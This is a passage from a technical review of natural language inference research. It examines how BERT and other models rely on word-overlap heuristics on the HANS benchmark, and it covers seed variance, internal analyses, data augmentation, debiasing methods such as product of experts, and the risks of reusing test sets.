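Suppose two researchers each fine-tune BERT once on MNLI in the same way and compare their scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. Each score has a standard deviation of 12 points, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17 points. If one researcher had added a new training technique that had no effect, a 17-point gain could easily occur by chance and seem to come from the technique.

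Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of luck. With *n* runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 12 × √(2/*n*). If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, luck alone produces a difference of more than twice this standard deviation about one time in twenty.

| Runs of each model | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 25 | 7 |
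| 100 | 3 |

By this standard, SPINN's two-point lead over BERT on the non-entailed subsequence items means very little, since BERT's score there has a standard deviation of two points. In Zhou and colleagues' results, however, BERT-large's ten-point lead over BERT-base on HANS is far too big to be luck, because it is a difference between averages of ten runs. RoBERTa-base and BERT-large have almost identical averages, so comparing one run of each could have put either ahead.

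Sellam and colleagues offer a more general method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for cases where both the seeds and the test items are limited. It draws one random sample of the available seeds and another of the test items, both with repeats allowed. It then computes the average score for this combination and repeats these steps many times. The spread of the averages shows how much the result might change with other seeds and items.

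The method works best when both versions of a model start from the same pretrained copies, because they can then be compared copy by copy. Sellam and colleagues used it to test whether doubling the length of BERT's pretraining helped. On MNLI, a gain of 0.7 points was clearly real. On RTE, a much less stable entailment test, a larger gain of 1.1 points could have been due to chance. Resampling the items in HANS only shows how a model might do on more sentences from the same templates, since the thirty subcases stay the same.

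Zhou and colleagues also recommend reporting the two parts of the variance separately. When the part from individual answers is small, the model is consistent on single items. A large part from answers that change together suggests that the model treats many of the items alike.

Repeated runs of larger models take a lot of compute. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for this reason, and uses three seeds itself. Results still vary between runs, though. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model produced a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error expected from the benchmark's size.

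Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, went further and pretrained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seed, on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models' final pretraining losses, which measure how badly they fit those data, were all within 5% of one another. After the models were fine-tuned on a new task within separate groups of cities, their best accuracy on questions that mixed the groups ranged from 7% to 50%.

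## What a low HANS score shows about how a model decides

The inference from a low HANS score to a heuristic has three premises:

1. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" on every HANS item.
2. The tested models answered "entailment" on nearly every item.
3. No other explanation fits their answers as well.

If all three premises are true, the models probably followed the heuristic. The design of HANS guarantees the first, and counting the models' answers settles the second, so the argument depends on ruling out other explanations. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the models' behaviour is "consistent with" the heuristics and that the scores suggest the models adopted them.

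| Other explanation | What would tell it apart | Does HANS have the items? |
|---|---|---|
| The models answer "entailment" by default when sentences are short or unfamiliar | Similar sentences with few shared words, such as "The lawyer near the actor ran" and "The judge slept" | No |
| Each extra shared word makes "entailment" more likely, and full overlap is nothing special | Pairs in which most of the hypothesis's words, but not all, come from the premise | No |
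| The models use one broad heuristic, not three | Nothing in the models' answers, because the broad heuristic already covers the other two | No, but it can detect a model that has only a narrower heuristic |
| The models follow a heuristic but have learned exceptions for particular words | Scores for each key word, and different hypotheses for the same key word | Yes, for the words in its templates |

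### A default answer for unusual sentences

HANS sentences are short, and most describe people such as senators, bankers and athletes seeing or helping one another. MNLI has few sentences like these. A model's MNLI score shows that it doesn't answer "entailment" to everything, but it might still do so whenever a pair looks unfamiliar. HANS can't test this because every item has full word overlap. The negated control pairs for the human participants include new words, but one of them is "not", which models already associate with contradiction.

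The best evidence comes from Rajaee and colleagues' test on SNLI, whose photo captions are also short and come from a source that MNLI doesn't include. The table shows how often BERT and RoBERTa answered "entailment" at every level of overlap, both when that answer was right and when it was wrong.

| Overlap | BERT: right / wrong | RoBERTa: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 5% | 77% / 6% |
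| Above 0% but under 20% | 56% / 3% | 69% / 4% |
| 20% to just under 40% | 65% / 5% | 79% / 6% |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74% / 8% | 86% / 10% |
| 60% to just under 80% | 85% / 14% | 92% / 16% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 93% / 17% | 96% / 7% |
| 100% | 99.7% / 87% | 99.7% / 82% |

The "wrong" figures are high only at full overlap. If the models answered "entailment" to any short, unfamiliar pair, the figures would be high in every row. At low overlap the models lean away from "entailment", which Rajaee and colleagues call the reverse bias. In one entailed pair with little overlap, the premise describes young people playing poker at a table and the hypothesis describes "youthful human beings" around "a flat surface". BERT misses almost half of such pairs. The test is imperfect because SNLI doesn't have the vocabulary of HANS, but it makes a general default to "entailment" unlikely.

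### Full overlap, or just a lot of it?

The same table suggests that BERT has both a gradual preference for shared words and a much stronger one when the hypothesis has no new words. Its rate of wrong "entailment" answers jumps from 17% to 87% when the hypothesis goes from one new word to none, which a gradual preference wouldn't predict. However, the "right" figures climb fairly steadily from the second row down, so BERT also responds to the degree of overlap.

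The size of the jump warrants caution because full overlap without entailment is rare in SNLI (probably fewer than a thousand pairs), and because Rajaee and colleagues warn that the labels in such unusual groups are noisy. If some of these pairs really are entailments, BERT was right about them.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model can fail HANS without having learned anything specific about full overlap. They trained BERT on small samples, using a prompt that turned each pair into a fill-in-the-blank question. Before this training, it scored 58% on the entailed half of HANS and 53% on the non-entailed half. After training on 32 examples, it scored 98% and 3%. A sample that small would usually contain no pairs with full overlap, because only about one MNLI training pair in 160 has it. BERT had presumably learned either a loose preference for overlap or a general lean towards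 "entailment". It was right on only 47% of MNLI at that stage, so a fully trained model may behave differently.

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) provide evidence for a gradual preference in older networks. They first examined 100 errors made by a leading MNLI model and attributed 29% of them to word overlap. In these cases, the model wrongly answered "entailment" when overlap was high or "neutral" when it was low.

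To test this on a larger scale, they added "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in MNLI's development set. The phrase is always true, so the correct label stays the same, but the hypothesis now shares a smaller proportion of its words with the premise. In a separate test, they added the phrase five times to the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged.

| Model | MNLI | Phrase added to hypothesis | Phrase added to premise |
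|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and Bansal's network | 74.2% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' network | 73.7% | 58.3% | 63.7% |
| Balazs and colleagues' network | 71.3% | 53.7% | 48.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Simple recurrent network | 70.2% | 57.0% | 49.7% |
| Bag of words | 63.5% | 53.6% | 48.0% |

With the phrase in the hypothesis, the models made many more errors, and a much larger share of those errors were wrong "neutral" answers. For InferSent, that share rose from 35% to 86%. Three people who judged a sample agreed with the original labels 91% of the time, so the odd ending didn't confuse human readers much. Naik and colleagues conclude that the models treat shared words as a strong sign of entailment and default to "neutral" when that sign is weak.

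The premise test complicates this conclusion. Adding words to the premise can't reduce the proportion of the hypothesis's words that appear there, yet three of the six models did worse on this test than on the other. The added words do reduce a symmetrical measure of overlap, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two sentences. So either the models respond to symmetrical overlap, or the added phrase disturbs them in some other way. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) gives a reason to suspect the latter. One model it tested had hand-made features for the overlap rate and for negation words. Added phrases should have greatly reduced that model's performance, but it didn't drop much.

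Naik and colleagues also replaced single words with their opposites, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The strict HANS heuristic doesn't apply to these pairs, because the new word isn't in the first sentence. The six models still got only 6% to 36% of the pairs right, and about 86% of their errors were "entailment" answers. A tendency to answer "entailment" more often as word overlap increases would explain this, but a model that can't tell "love" from "hate" would make the same mistake.

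For networks of that generation, such as DA and ESIM, a gradual preference therefore explains the HANS scores about as well as a strict rule does. For BERT, the jump at full overlap is better explained by something closer to the strict rule. McCoy, Min and Linzen cite the MNLI pair about the mare Whitebelly, which all 100 of their BERT models got wrong, as further evidence of the lexical overlap heuristic. But the hypothesis contains one word, "kept", that is not in the premise, so the pair fits a gradual preference better. The correct label is contradiction, so some of the wrong answers may have been "neutral" rather than the "entailment" that the heuristic predicts.

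### One heuristic or three, and exceptions to them

The lexical overlap heuristic covers every case of the other two, so a model that holds all three heuristics gives the same answers as one that holds only lexical overlap, and no test of behaviour can distinguish them. But HANS can detect a model that has only a narrower heuristic, because such a model should do well on the non-entailed items that rearrange the premise's words.

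DA and ESIM got almost none of those items right, so the broadest heuristic is enough to explain their answers. BERT did better when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words than when it copied an unbroken sequence of them, both in the original experiment and on average across the 100 later runs. This suggests it relied more on adjacent words than a pure overlap rule would.

However, the order of difficulty doesn't follow the hierarchy of heuristics. BERT also did better on the constituent items than on the subsequence items, even though every constituent is a subsequence. The subsequence sentences may simply be harder, but McCoy and colleagues also suggest that a model may follow a general heuristic with exceptions for certain cases.

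BERT's results on conditionals look like such an exception. It often rejected the clause after "if" or "unless" but almost never the main clause, so it had learned something narrower than the meaning of those words. DA was right on 14% of the clauses after such words, and since it can't use word order, it must have relied on which words were present. A model can make a few such exceptions and still use a heuristic, but "the model follows the heuristic" then describes it less exactly.

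### Evidence from inside the models

All the evidence so far comes from models' answers. Two studies instead examined the weights and internal activity of the BERT models from the 100 runs. They compared the models that did best on the non-entailed lexical overlap items ("generalising" models) with those that did worst ("heuristic" models). The labels are relative, since even the best model got only 55% of those items right.

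Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, blended pairs of models. Two models of the same design have matching lists of weights, so it is possible to average them, or to mix them in any other proportion, and test the result as a new model. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two lists and α is a number between 0 and 1, the blend is

αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂.

Juneja and colleagues measured each blend's loss, a number that is larger when the model fits the data worse, on ordinary MNLI pairs. For every blend, they compared the loss with the figure on a straight line between the losses of the two original models. The largest excess is called the barrier:

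barrier = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)].

If each setting of a model's weights is a place on a map and the loss is its height, training moves downhill, and two models with no barrier between them lie in the same valley. Juneja and colleagues found low barriers between pairs of heuristic models and between pairs of generalising models, but high barriers between a heuristic model and a generalising one.

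They then grouped the models by these barriers alone, without any HANS items, and found two clusters. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items much better than the steepness of the loss around the model did. The differences in HANS scores therefore correspond to differences in how the models handle ordinary text, and are not just a reaction to strange sentences.

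The clusters also suggest that the models use more than one heuristic. Models that did better on rearranged words tended to do worse on constituents. If the models differed only in how strongly they followed one broad heuristic, those that did better on one should also have done better on the other. Juneja and colleagues infer that the smaller cluster treats sentences as unordered words, while the larger one is aware of phrases and uses heuristics based on them. So the "generalising" models may have replaced one shortcut with another. The two clusters also differ in their accuracy on MNLI, so a simpler difference might be involved as well.

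BERT processes its input in a series of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) ran sentence pairs through the early layers of a model from one run and then the later layers of a model from another, and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. If the two models represent sentences in the same way where they are joined, accuracy should hardly change.

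They did this with the ten best and ten worst models. Joins in the early layers barely reduced accuracy, whichever models they combined. When more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model, joining a heuristic model to a generalising one reduced accuracy significantly, while joining two models of the same kind still had almost no effect. A statistical comparison of the models' internal activity also separated the two groups only in the later layers.

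Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build similar, generally useful features first and differ in how they use them at the end. But all 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, so their early layers would be interchangeable anyway if fine-tuning changed them very little. Neither study shows that the heuristic models compute word overlap.

*The Heuristic Core* (2024) studies the mechanism more directly by disabling attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Removing one head reduced accuracy on subject-object swaps by more than 40%, and removing three made accuracy on unusual items collapse. These heads belong to a small group that underlies the heuristic, and the paper concludes that other heads build more complex behaviour on top of it. It also suggests that some heads in the small group may detect word overlap even before fine-tuning. A model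 that does better on HANS may therefore still contain the heuristic and correct its output, at least in networks of BERT's size.

### What a high score would show

A model that does well on both halves of HANS can't be following the lexical overlap heuristic, which gives the wrong answer on every non-entailed item. A high score therefore supports a firmer conclusion than a low one, but it doesn't show what the model uses instead.

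McCoy and colleagues found evidence that models can learn a new shortcut from HANS-like training data. They added HANS-like items to the training data but left out six of the thirty subcases at a time. In one experiment, the training data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones. All four models then scored 0% on entailed passives, although they had scored at least 95% on them after training on MNLI alone. They had apparently learned that a passive premise means non-entailment, a rule that would score 100% on a test containing only non-entailed passives. Leaving out a subcase did not always lead to a new shortcut. BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps after training on MNLI alone, but 100% after training with HANS-like items that included no such swaps.

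Naik and colleagues saw a similar problem with added phrases. Retraining the simple recurrent network on hypotheses ending in "and false is not true" raised its accuracy on such pairs from 51% to 69%. When they changed the phrase to "green is not red", its accuracy was 49%.

A higher score on the non-entailed half may also just mean that a model answers "entailment" less often. Rajaee and colleagues tried a debiasing method in which a small, weak model learns the superficial cues, so that the main model gains less from learning them. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed half rose from 29% to 62%, but its accuracy on the entailed half fell from 99% to 72%. Before debiasing, the share of pairs it labeled "entailment" was 28 points higher on the entailed half than on the non-entailed half, and afterward it was only 34 points higher. On SNLI pairs with little word overlap, the debiased models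 missed entailments about as often as before. HANS has no such pairs, so a model could get a perfect score and still have this weakness.

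## Whether the training data or the model is at fault

Models trained on MNLI might fail HANS because they lack some knowledge of syntax, or because they have the knowledge but MNLI never taught them to use it. Min and colleagues set out these two explanations for BERT:

- Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis: pretraining did not give BERT the syntactic information that the HANS items require.
- Missed Connection Hypothesis: BERT has the information, but MNLI has too few examples to show that the task depends on it.

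Both could be true, for different constructions.

The two explanations predict different results if a researcher adds a few hundred examples of one construction to MNLI, such as pairs that swap subject and object. If BERT already keeps track of who did what to whom, the new examples only have to show that the label depends on this. A few hundred should be enough, and BERT should also improve on relative clauses and other constructions that require the same knowledge. If BERT lacks the knowledge, it has to learn separately how each construction affects entailment. A few hundred examples would then help little, and examples of swaps would not help with relative clauses.

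McCoy and colleagues already suspected that the training data was at fault. BERT is good at predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural, which requires it to distinguish the verb's subject from its object. MNLI is far smaller than the text used in pretraining, so fine-tuning on it is unlikely to have removed this ability. Yet their fine-tuned BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps. This argument supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a model might identify which noun a verb agrees with and still be unable to compare the roles of nouns across two sentences.

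### Training on HANS-like items

To test their suspicion, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the thirty HANS subcases to MNLI, which made the training set about 8% larger. After retraining, all four models got at least 92% of the entailed items right for each heuristic. The table gives their scores on the non-entailed items and their accuracy on MNLI before and after retraining, in percent.

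| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI before | MNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

ESIM improved from scores of 1% or 2% on these items, so its design had not prevented it from solving them. DA, which ignores word order, still failed on most of the lexical overlap items.

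BERT's perfect score doesn't show which of the two hypotheses is right, because 1,000 examples of each subcase may be enough to teach it every pattern from scratch. BERT also scored higher than the three linguists, who got 97% without training on HANS labels. A model that matches the HANS labels even where linguists don't has probably learned which label goes with which template.

To check for this, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, leaving out six subcases each time, and tested the models on the missing six. BERT averaged 56% on the non-entailed subcases it had not trained on, compared with 12% after training on MNLI alone. Its average on the entailed subcases fell from 97% to 73%.

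"Right for the Wrong Reasons" left both the entailed and non-entailed versions of six constructions out of the HANS-like training items. The table compares BERT's scores after training on MNLI alone with its scores after training on MNLI and the remaining items.

| Construction left out | Entailed: MNLI alone | Entailed: with other items | Non-entailed: MNLI alone | Non-entailed: with other items |
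|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("certainly", "probably") | 100% | 96% | 8% | 84% |
| Prepositional phrases (lexical overlap) | 100% | 100% | 25% | 97% |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap) | 99% | 100% | 18% | 84% |
| Clause after a verb ("remembered", "said") | 99% | 43% | 22% | 98% |
| Clause after "because", "unless" and similar words | 100% | 3% | 50% | 100% |
| Main clause beside such a clause | 100% | 97% | 0% | 17% |

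BERT clearly succeeded on the adverbs. It must have learned the difference between "certainly" and "probably" from pretraining or from MNLI, and examples of other constructions apparently taught it to use that difference, as the Missed Connection Hypothesis predicts.

The 100% score for clauses after "unless" is misleading, because BERT also labeled 97% of the clauses after words like "because" as "non-entailment", all of which it had labeled correctly before. It had switched from treating both kinds of clause as entailed to treating them as not entailed.

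BERT failed in a similar way on passives. It scored 0% on entailed passives after training on non-entailed ones, and 0% on non-entailed passives after training on entailed ones, as it had before retraining.

All these scores come from single runs. BERT's scores on some subcases vary by tens of points between runs, so only the largest changes mean much.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparatives from Dasgupta and colleagues' template-generated set. These sentences use a construction and vocabulary that HANS doesn't have, and many are implausible. One of the long ones begins "the famous and arrogant cat is not more nasty than the dog with glasses". After training with HANS-like items, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 100%.

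BERT had therefore learned something that applies beyond the HANS templates, but mainly to short sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest this is because most HANS sentences are short. If BERT had learned that word order affects entailment in general, it should have done better on the long pairs too.

### A few hundred examples from MNLI

Min and colleagues tested the two hypotheses more directly, with sets of only 101, 405 and 1,215 added examples. They made the examples from MNLI's own sentences so that the vocabulary and style would differ from those of HANS. Their program used MNLI's parse trees to find sentences with full noun phrases as subject and object, and skipped those whose main verb was "be" or "have". It then either swapped the subject and object (inversion) or made the sentence passive (passivization).

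One MNLI hypothesis is "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", which inversion turns into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Min and colleagues could pair the inverted sentence with the original MNLI premise, which began "There are 16 El Grecos", or with the original hypothesis. Pairing it with the hypothesis produces two sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings, much like the swaps in HANS.

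They trained BERT five times with each set, and 15 times with each size of the most successful kind of set. They compared these runs with the 100 earlier runs on MNLI alone. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84% throughout.

Inversion worked best, with each new sentence paired with the hypothesis it came from. The largest set, about 0.3% the size of MNLI's training set, raised accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items from 28% to 73%. These figures match those for the short comparatives only by coincidence, since the two experiments used different added data and different test items.

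The next table shows how BERT's accuracy changed with the number of inversion examples.

| HANS items | Label | None | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrases (lexical overlap) | Non-entailment | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clauses (lexical overlap) | Non-entailment | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunctions | Non-entailment | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
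| Passives | Non-entailment | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| NP/S ("heard the secretary resigned") | Non-entailment | 2% | 3% | 47% | 50% |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | Non-entailment | 12% | 21% | 21% | 23% |
| All constituent items | Non-entailment | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| All lexical overlap items | Entailment | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| All subsequence items | Entailment | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
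| All constituent items | Entailment | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

The gains on relative clauses, prepositional phrases and conjunctions support the Missed Connection Hypothesis, since the added data contained only swaps. They are also hard to explain by a simple rule against reordering the nouns. For example, "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists", although the banker comes before the tourists in both sentences.

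Part of the improvement came from answering "entailment" less often. On the lexical overlap items, the largest set reduced wrong "entailment" answers from 72% to 27%, but it also reduced correct ones from 96% to 77%. The gap between the two rates still grew from 24 to 50 points, so BERT had become much better at telling the labels apart. On the subsequence items, the gap grew only from 4 to 8 points, so BERT had learned little about unbroken runs of words, except in the NP/S sentences.

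The 13% accuracy on non-entailed passives is worse than it looks, because with the largest set BERT answered "entailment" more often for these pairs (87%) than for the entailed passives (67%). A model that had learned to predict entailment less often when two nouns trade places would show this pattern, since the nouns trade places only in the entailed passive pairs.

Min and colleagues suggest that the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis may be true for passives. Adding 1,215 passivization examples didn't help either, and BERT scored only 1% on the non-entailed passives afterward. But it scored 100% when McCoy and colleagues gave it 1,000 examples of each HANS passive subcase. BERT can therefore learn to handle passives in at least one sentence pattern, but seems to need many more examples of the right form.

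The number of examples needed is still unclear. Increasing it from 405 to 1,215 improved results on some subcases and worsened them on others. Min and colleagues drew each set only once, so the drop from 29% to 13% on passives may be due to the particular sentences in the sets.

### Teaching a model that word order matters

BERT might have needed to learn only that word order matters, not how it affects entailment. To test this, Min and colleagues added training pairs in which they had shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label. BERT might have learned from these pairs that disordered words don't predict the label, and so stopped relying on shared words. Its accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items was 26%, 19% and 35% with the three set sizes, no reliable improvement on the 28% it scored without added pairs.

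Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, had more success with a different use of shuffled text. They gave BERT an additional label, "invalid", and trained it on as many shuffled examples as ordinary ones. They shuffled single words in some sentences and groups of two or three words in others. The model then labelled about 95% or more of the shuffled MNLI test pairs as invalid, but about 1% of the ordinary pairs.

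On HANS, the model's accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38% on the non-entailed subsequence items and from 3% to 11% on the non-entailed constituent items. Accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap items fell, possibly because the model no longer used the shortcut that had made them easy.

Shuffled sentences contain no information about how syntax affects entailment, so this result fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis. The labels in Min and colleagues' control were random, so BERT could learn nothing from word order, whereas in the later experiment it could predict the "invalid" label only from word order. The later experiment also used far more shuffled examples, which may explain part of the difference in results.

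### Product of experts

Debiasing leaves the training examples alone and changes how much a model gains from using a shortcut. One such method, product of experts, trains a model together with a second model that knows only the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, do this in two stages:

1. They train a small shortcut model on features such as how many words the two sentences share, and then keep it fixed.
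2. They multiply its predictions by those of the main model, such as BERT, and train the main model to make the product correct.

After training, they discard the shortcut model and use the main model alone.

Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that the main model gives to label *c*, and *b*(*c*) the probability from the shortcut model. The combined probability is

P(*c*) = *p*(*c*) × *b*(*c*) / Σ *p*(*k*) × *b*(*k*),

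where the sum covers all three labels and makes the combined probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The shortcut model strongly favors entailment, and the main model slightly favors neutral.

| Label | Shortcut model | Main model | Multiplied | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.270 | 0.885 |
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.082 |
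| Contradiction | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.033 |

Each training step raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 minus the probability of that label. If the correct label is entailment, ordinary training would use the main model's own probability, so the increase would be proportional to 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. With the product, it is proportional to 1 − 0.885 = 0.115, about a sixth as much. The main model learns little from this pair because the shortcut model already predicts its label well.

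If the correct label is neutral, the push grows from 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 to 1 − 0.082 = 0.918. Pairs on which the shortcut fails therefore influence the model more than usual. This matters for MNLI, where only 261 pairs go against the lexical overlap heuristic.

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) train both models at the same time, but don't let the shortcut model's errors affect any part that the two models share. They also propose a simpler method, debiased focal loss, which multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − *b*)², where *b* is the shortcut model's probability for the correct label. In the example above, this weight is 0.01 if the correct label is entailment and 0.90 if it is neutral. They report gains of up to 7.4 points on HANS.

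*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* uses the same principle. It first trains a model on known shortcut features, then trains the main model to account for what the first model can't predict.

Multiplying the predictions makes sense only if, among pairs with the same correct label, the shortcut features are unrelated to everything else in the pair. Clark and colleagues showed how the method can fail when they are related by adding two artificial markers to MNLI hypotheses. The first usually gave away the label, and the second showed when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the shortcut model's expected mistakes. When the first marker was random, the main model gave the label it indicated an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it about 33%.

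To avoid this overcorrection, Clark and colleagues used a "learned mixin", in which the main model sets the shortcut model's weight for each example. Because training can drive that weight to zero and leave the main model to learn the shortcut, they also tried adding a penalty that discourages this.

Min and colleagues compared published HANS results for several of these methods with their own. The overall score is useful here because it doesn't rise when a model merely answers "entailment" less often.

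| Training method for BERT | Entailed half | Non-entailed: lexical overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI alone | 98% | 28% | 5% | 13% | 57% |
| 1,215 inversion examples | 86% | 73% | 23% | 18% | 62% |
| Product of experts | 96% | 62% | 19% | 30% | 67% |
| Residual fitting | 75% | 71% | 41% | 61% | 66% |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 78% | 77% | 45% | 60% | 69% |

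Product of experts more than doubled accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items and lost only two points on the entailed half. Residual fitting and the learned mixin did much better on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent items, but got over a fifth of the entailed items wrong.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that MNLI lacks the necessary examples. Debiasing adds no data, so whatever BERT learned about the non-entailed items came from MNLI or from pretraining. MNLI apparently contains some useful evidence, so the training procedure is partly at fault. Ordinary training hardly uses that evidence because the shortcut already gives the right answer so often.

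Later methods don't need anyone to mark which examples follow a shortcut. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reports that one such method, Bias Experts, raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items from 52% to 84%. Accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence items rose only from 10% to 26%, and on the constituent items from 18% to 45%. Accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap items fell from 99.5% to 88.4%.

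### Automatically discovered shortcuts

*UNMASK* (2026) finds the shortcuts automatically before applying product of experts. A language model proposes surface patterns from unlabelled MNLI examples, each written as a short piece of code that checks whether a sentence pair has it. The method keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label. It then edits sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and measures whether the trained model's prediction changes.

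This produced ten patterns, and BERT relied on nine of them. Three of the nine measure word overlap, for example by checking whether the two sentences share more than two words. Removing one of these three patterns lowered BERT's probability for entailment by 11 to 15 points on average. The shortcut model in product of experts then used the patterns that had passed this test.

The next table gives BERT's HANS scores as the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

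| HANS items | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 52.4 ± 1.7% | 63.8 ± 4.1% |
| Non-entailed lexical overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8% | 54.3 ± 18.9% |
| Non-entailed subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2% | 15.3 ± 2.7% |
| Non-entailed constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9% | 29.0 ± 1.9% |

Accuracy on the entailed half stayed above 97%, and accuracy on MNLI changed by no more than 1.2 points. A variant that also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label reached 65.0% overall. RoBERTa had less room to improve and rose from 74.5% to 78.0% with product of experts.

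The 45-point gain on non-entailed lexical overlap is probably real, but three runs with such large standard deviations are too few to establish its size. The method also didn't remove the shortcuts completely. In another test with edited sentences, it reduced BERT's reliance on the verified patterns by 52% on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

Comparing gains across papers is risky too. Before any debiasing, BERT-base averaged 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap items in UNMASK, 28% in the 100 runs, and 52% in the Bias Experts paper. Differences in training settings and random seeds can therefore affect scores as much as the choice of debiasing method.

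### Why a reused test loses its independence

A test fairly estimates how a model will do on new material only if nobody used the test to build or choose the model. Training on HANS-like items breaks this condition, so BERT's 100% score shows only that it had learned the patterns of the thirty subcases. Its scores on the subcases left out of training and on the comparatives are better evidence of how well it could handle unfamiliar constructions.

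Min and colleagues avoided HANS vocabulary, but their inversion examples have the same basic form as the HANS subject-object swaps. The 100% score on swaps is therefore not an independent result. The 83% score on relative clauses is more informative, because the added examples didn't demonstrate that construction.

A test can also influence a method's design even when the training data contain nothing from it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave their shortcut model features based on the syntactic heuristics that HANS targets. A higher HANS score shows that the method can suppress a shortcut researchers have already identified, but not that it would help with one they haven't noticed. UNMASK reduces this problem by searching for shortcuts automatically. However, GPT-4o, which proposed the patterns, may well have learned about the overlap heuristic from papers on HANS.

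Another problem is using test scores to choose between versions of a model. Clark and colleagues had no separate data for setting the penalty strength in their learned mixin, so they chose it using results on the test set. They acknowledge this is an important caveat.

Suppose ten settings are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 12 points, as BERT's did on the non-entailed lexical overlap items. If the scores follow a bell curve, picking the highest score will overstate the true level by about 18 points on average.

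Min and colleagues also used HANS scores to pick their best method from 27 combinations of method and set size. But they averaged at least five runs for each combination, which reduces the standard deviation of each average to about 5 points. Picking the best of 27 equally good methods would then add about 11 points by luck, far less than the 45 points they gained.

Other datasets can provide a more independent check. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested their debiased models on 12 other NLI datasets and report that the models generally transferred better than before. In UNMASK, by contrast, product of experts raised BERT's HANS score by 11 points but left its SNLI accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.2% compared with 80.1%.

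## How large language models do on HANS and newer template sets

A large language model can take an NLI test without being trained on MNLI. A researcher describes the task in a prompt and reads the answer from the text the model generates to continue it. The prompt may include solved examples, but these don't change the model's weights. A low HANS score in this setting doesn't show what the model learned from MNLI, and it has more possible causes than a low score from a model trained on MNLI.

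### Megatron-Turing NLG on the thirty subcases

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* gives scores on all thirty HANS subcases for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion weights. The model is now of historical interest, but none of the newer papers discussed below give scores on all thirty.

The model had to continue each pair with "True" or "False". Without examples, it gave these two words only 70% of its probability on average, and it strongly favored one of them regardless of the pair. Two solved examples raised that share to 100% and reduced the bias. Two examples also worked best for most saved versions of the model. GPT-2, a much smaller model, did not do significantly better than chance with any number of examples.

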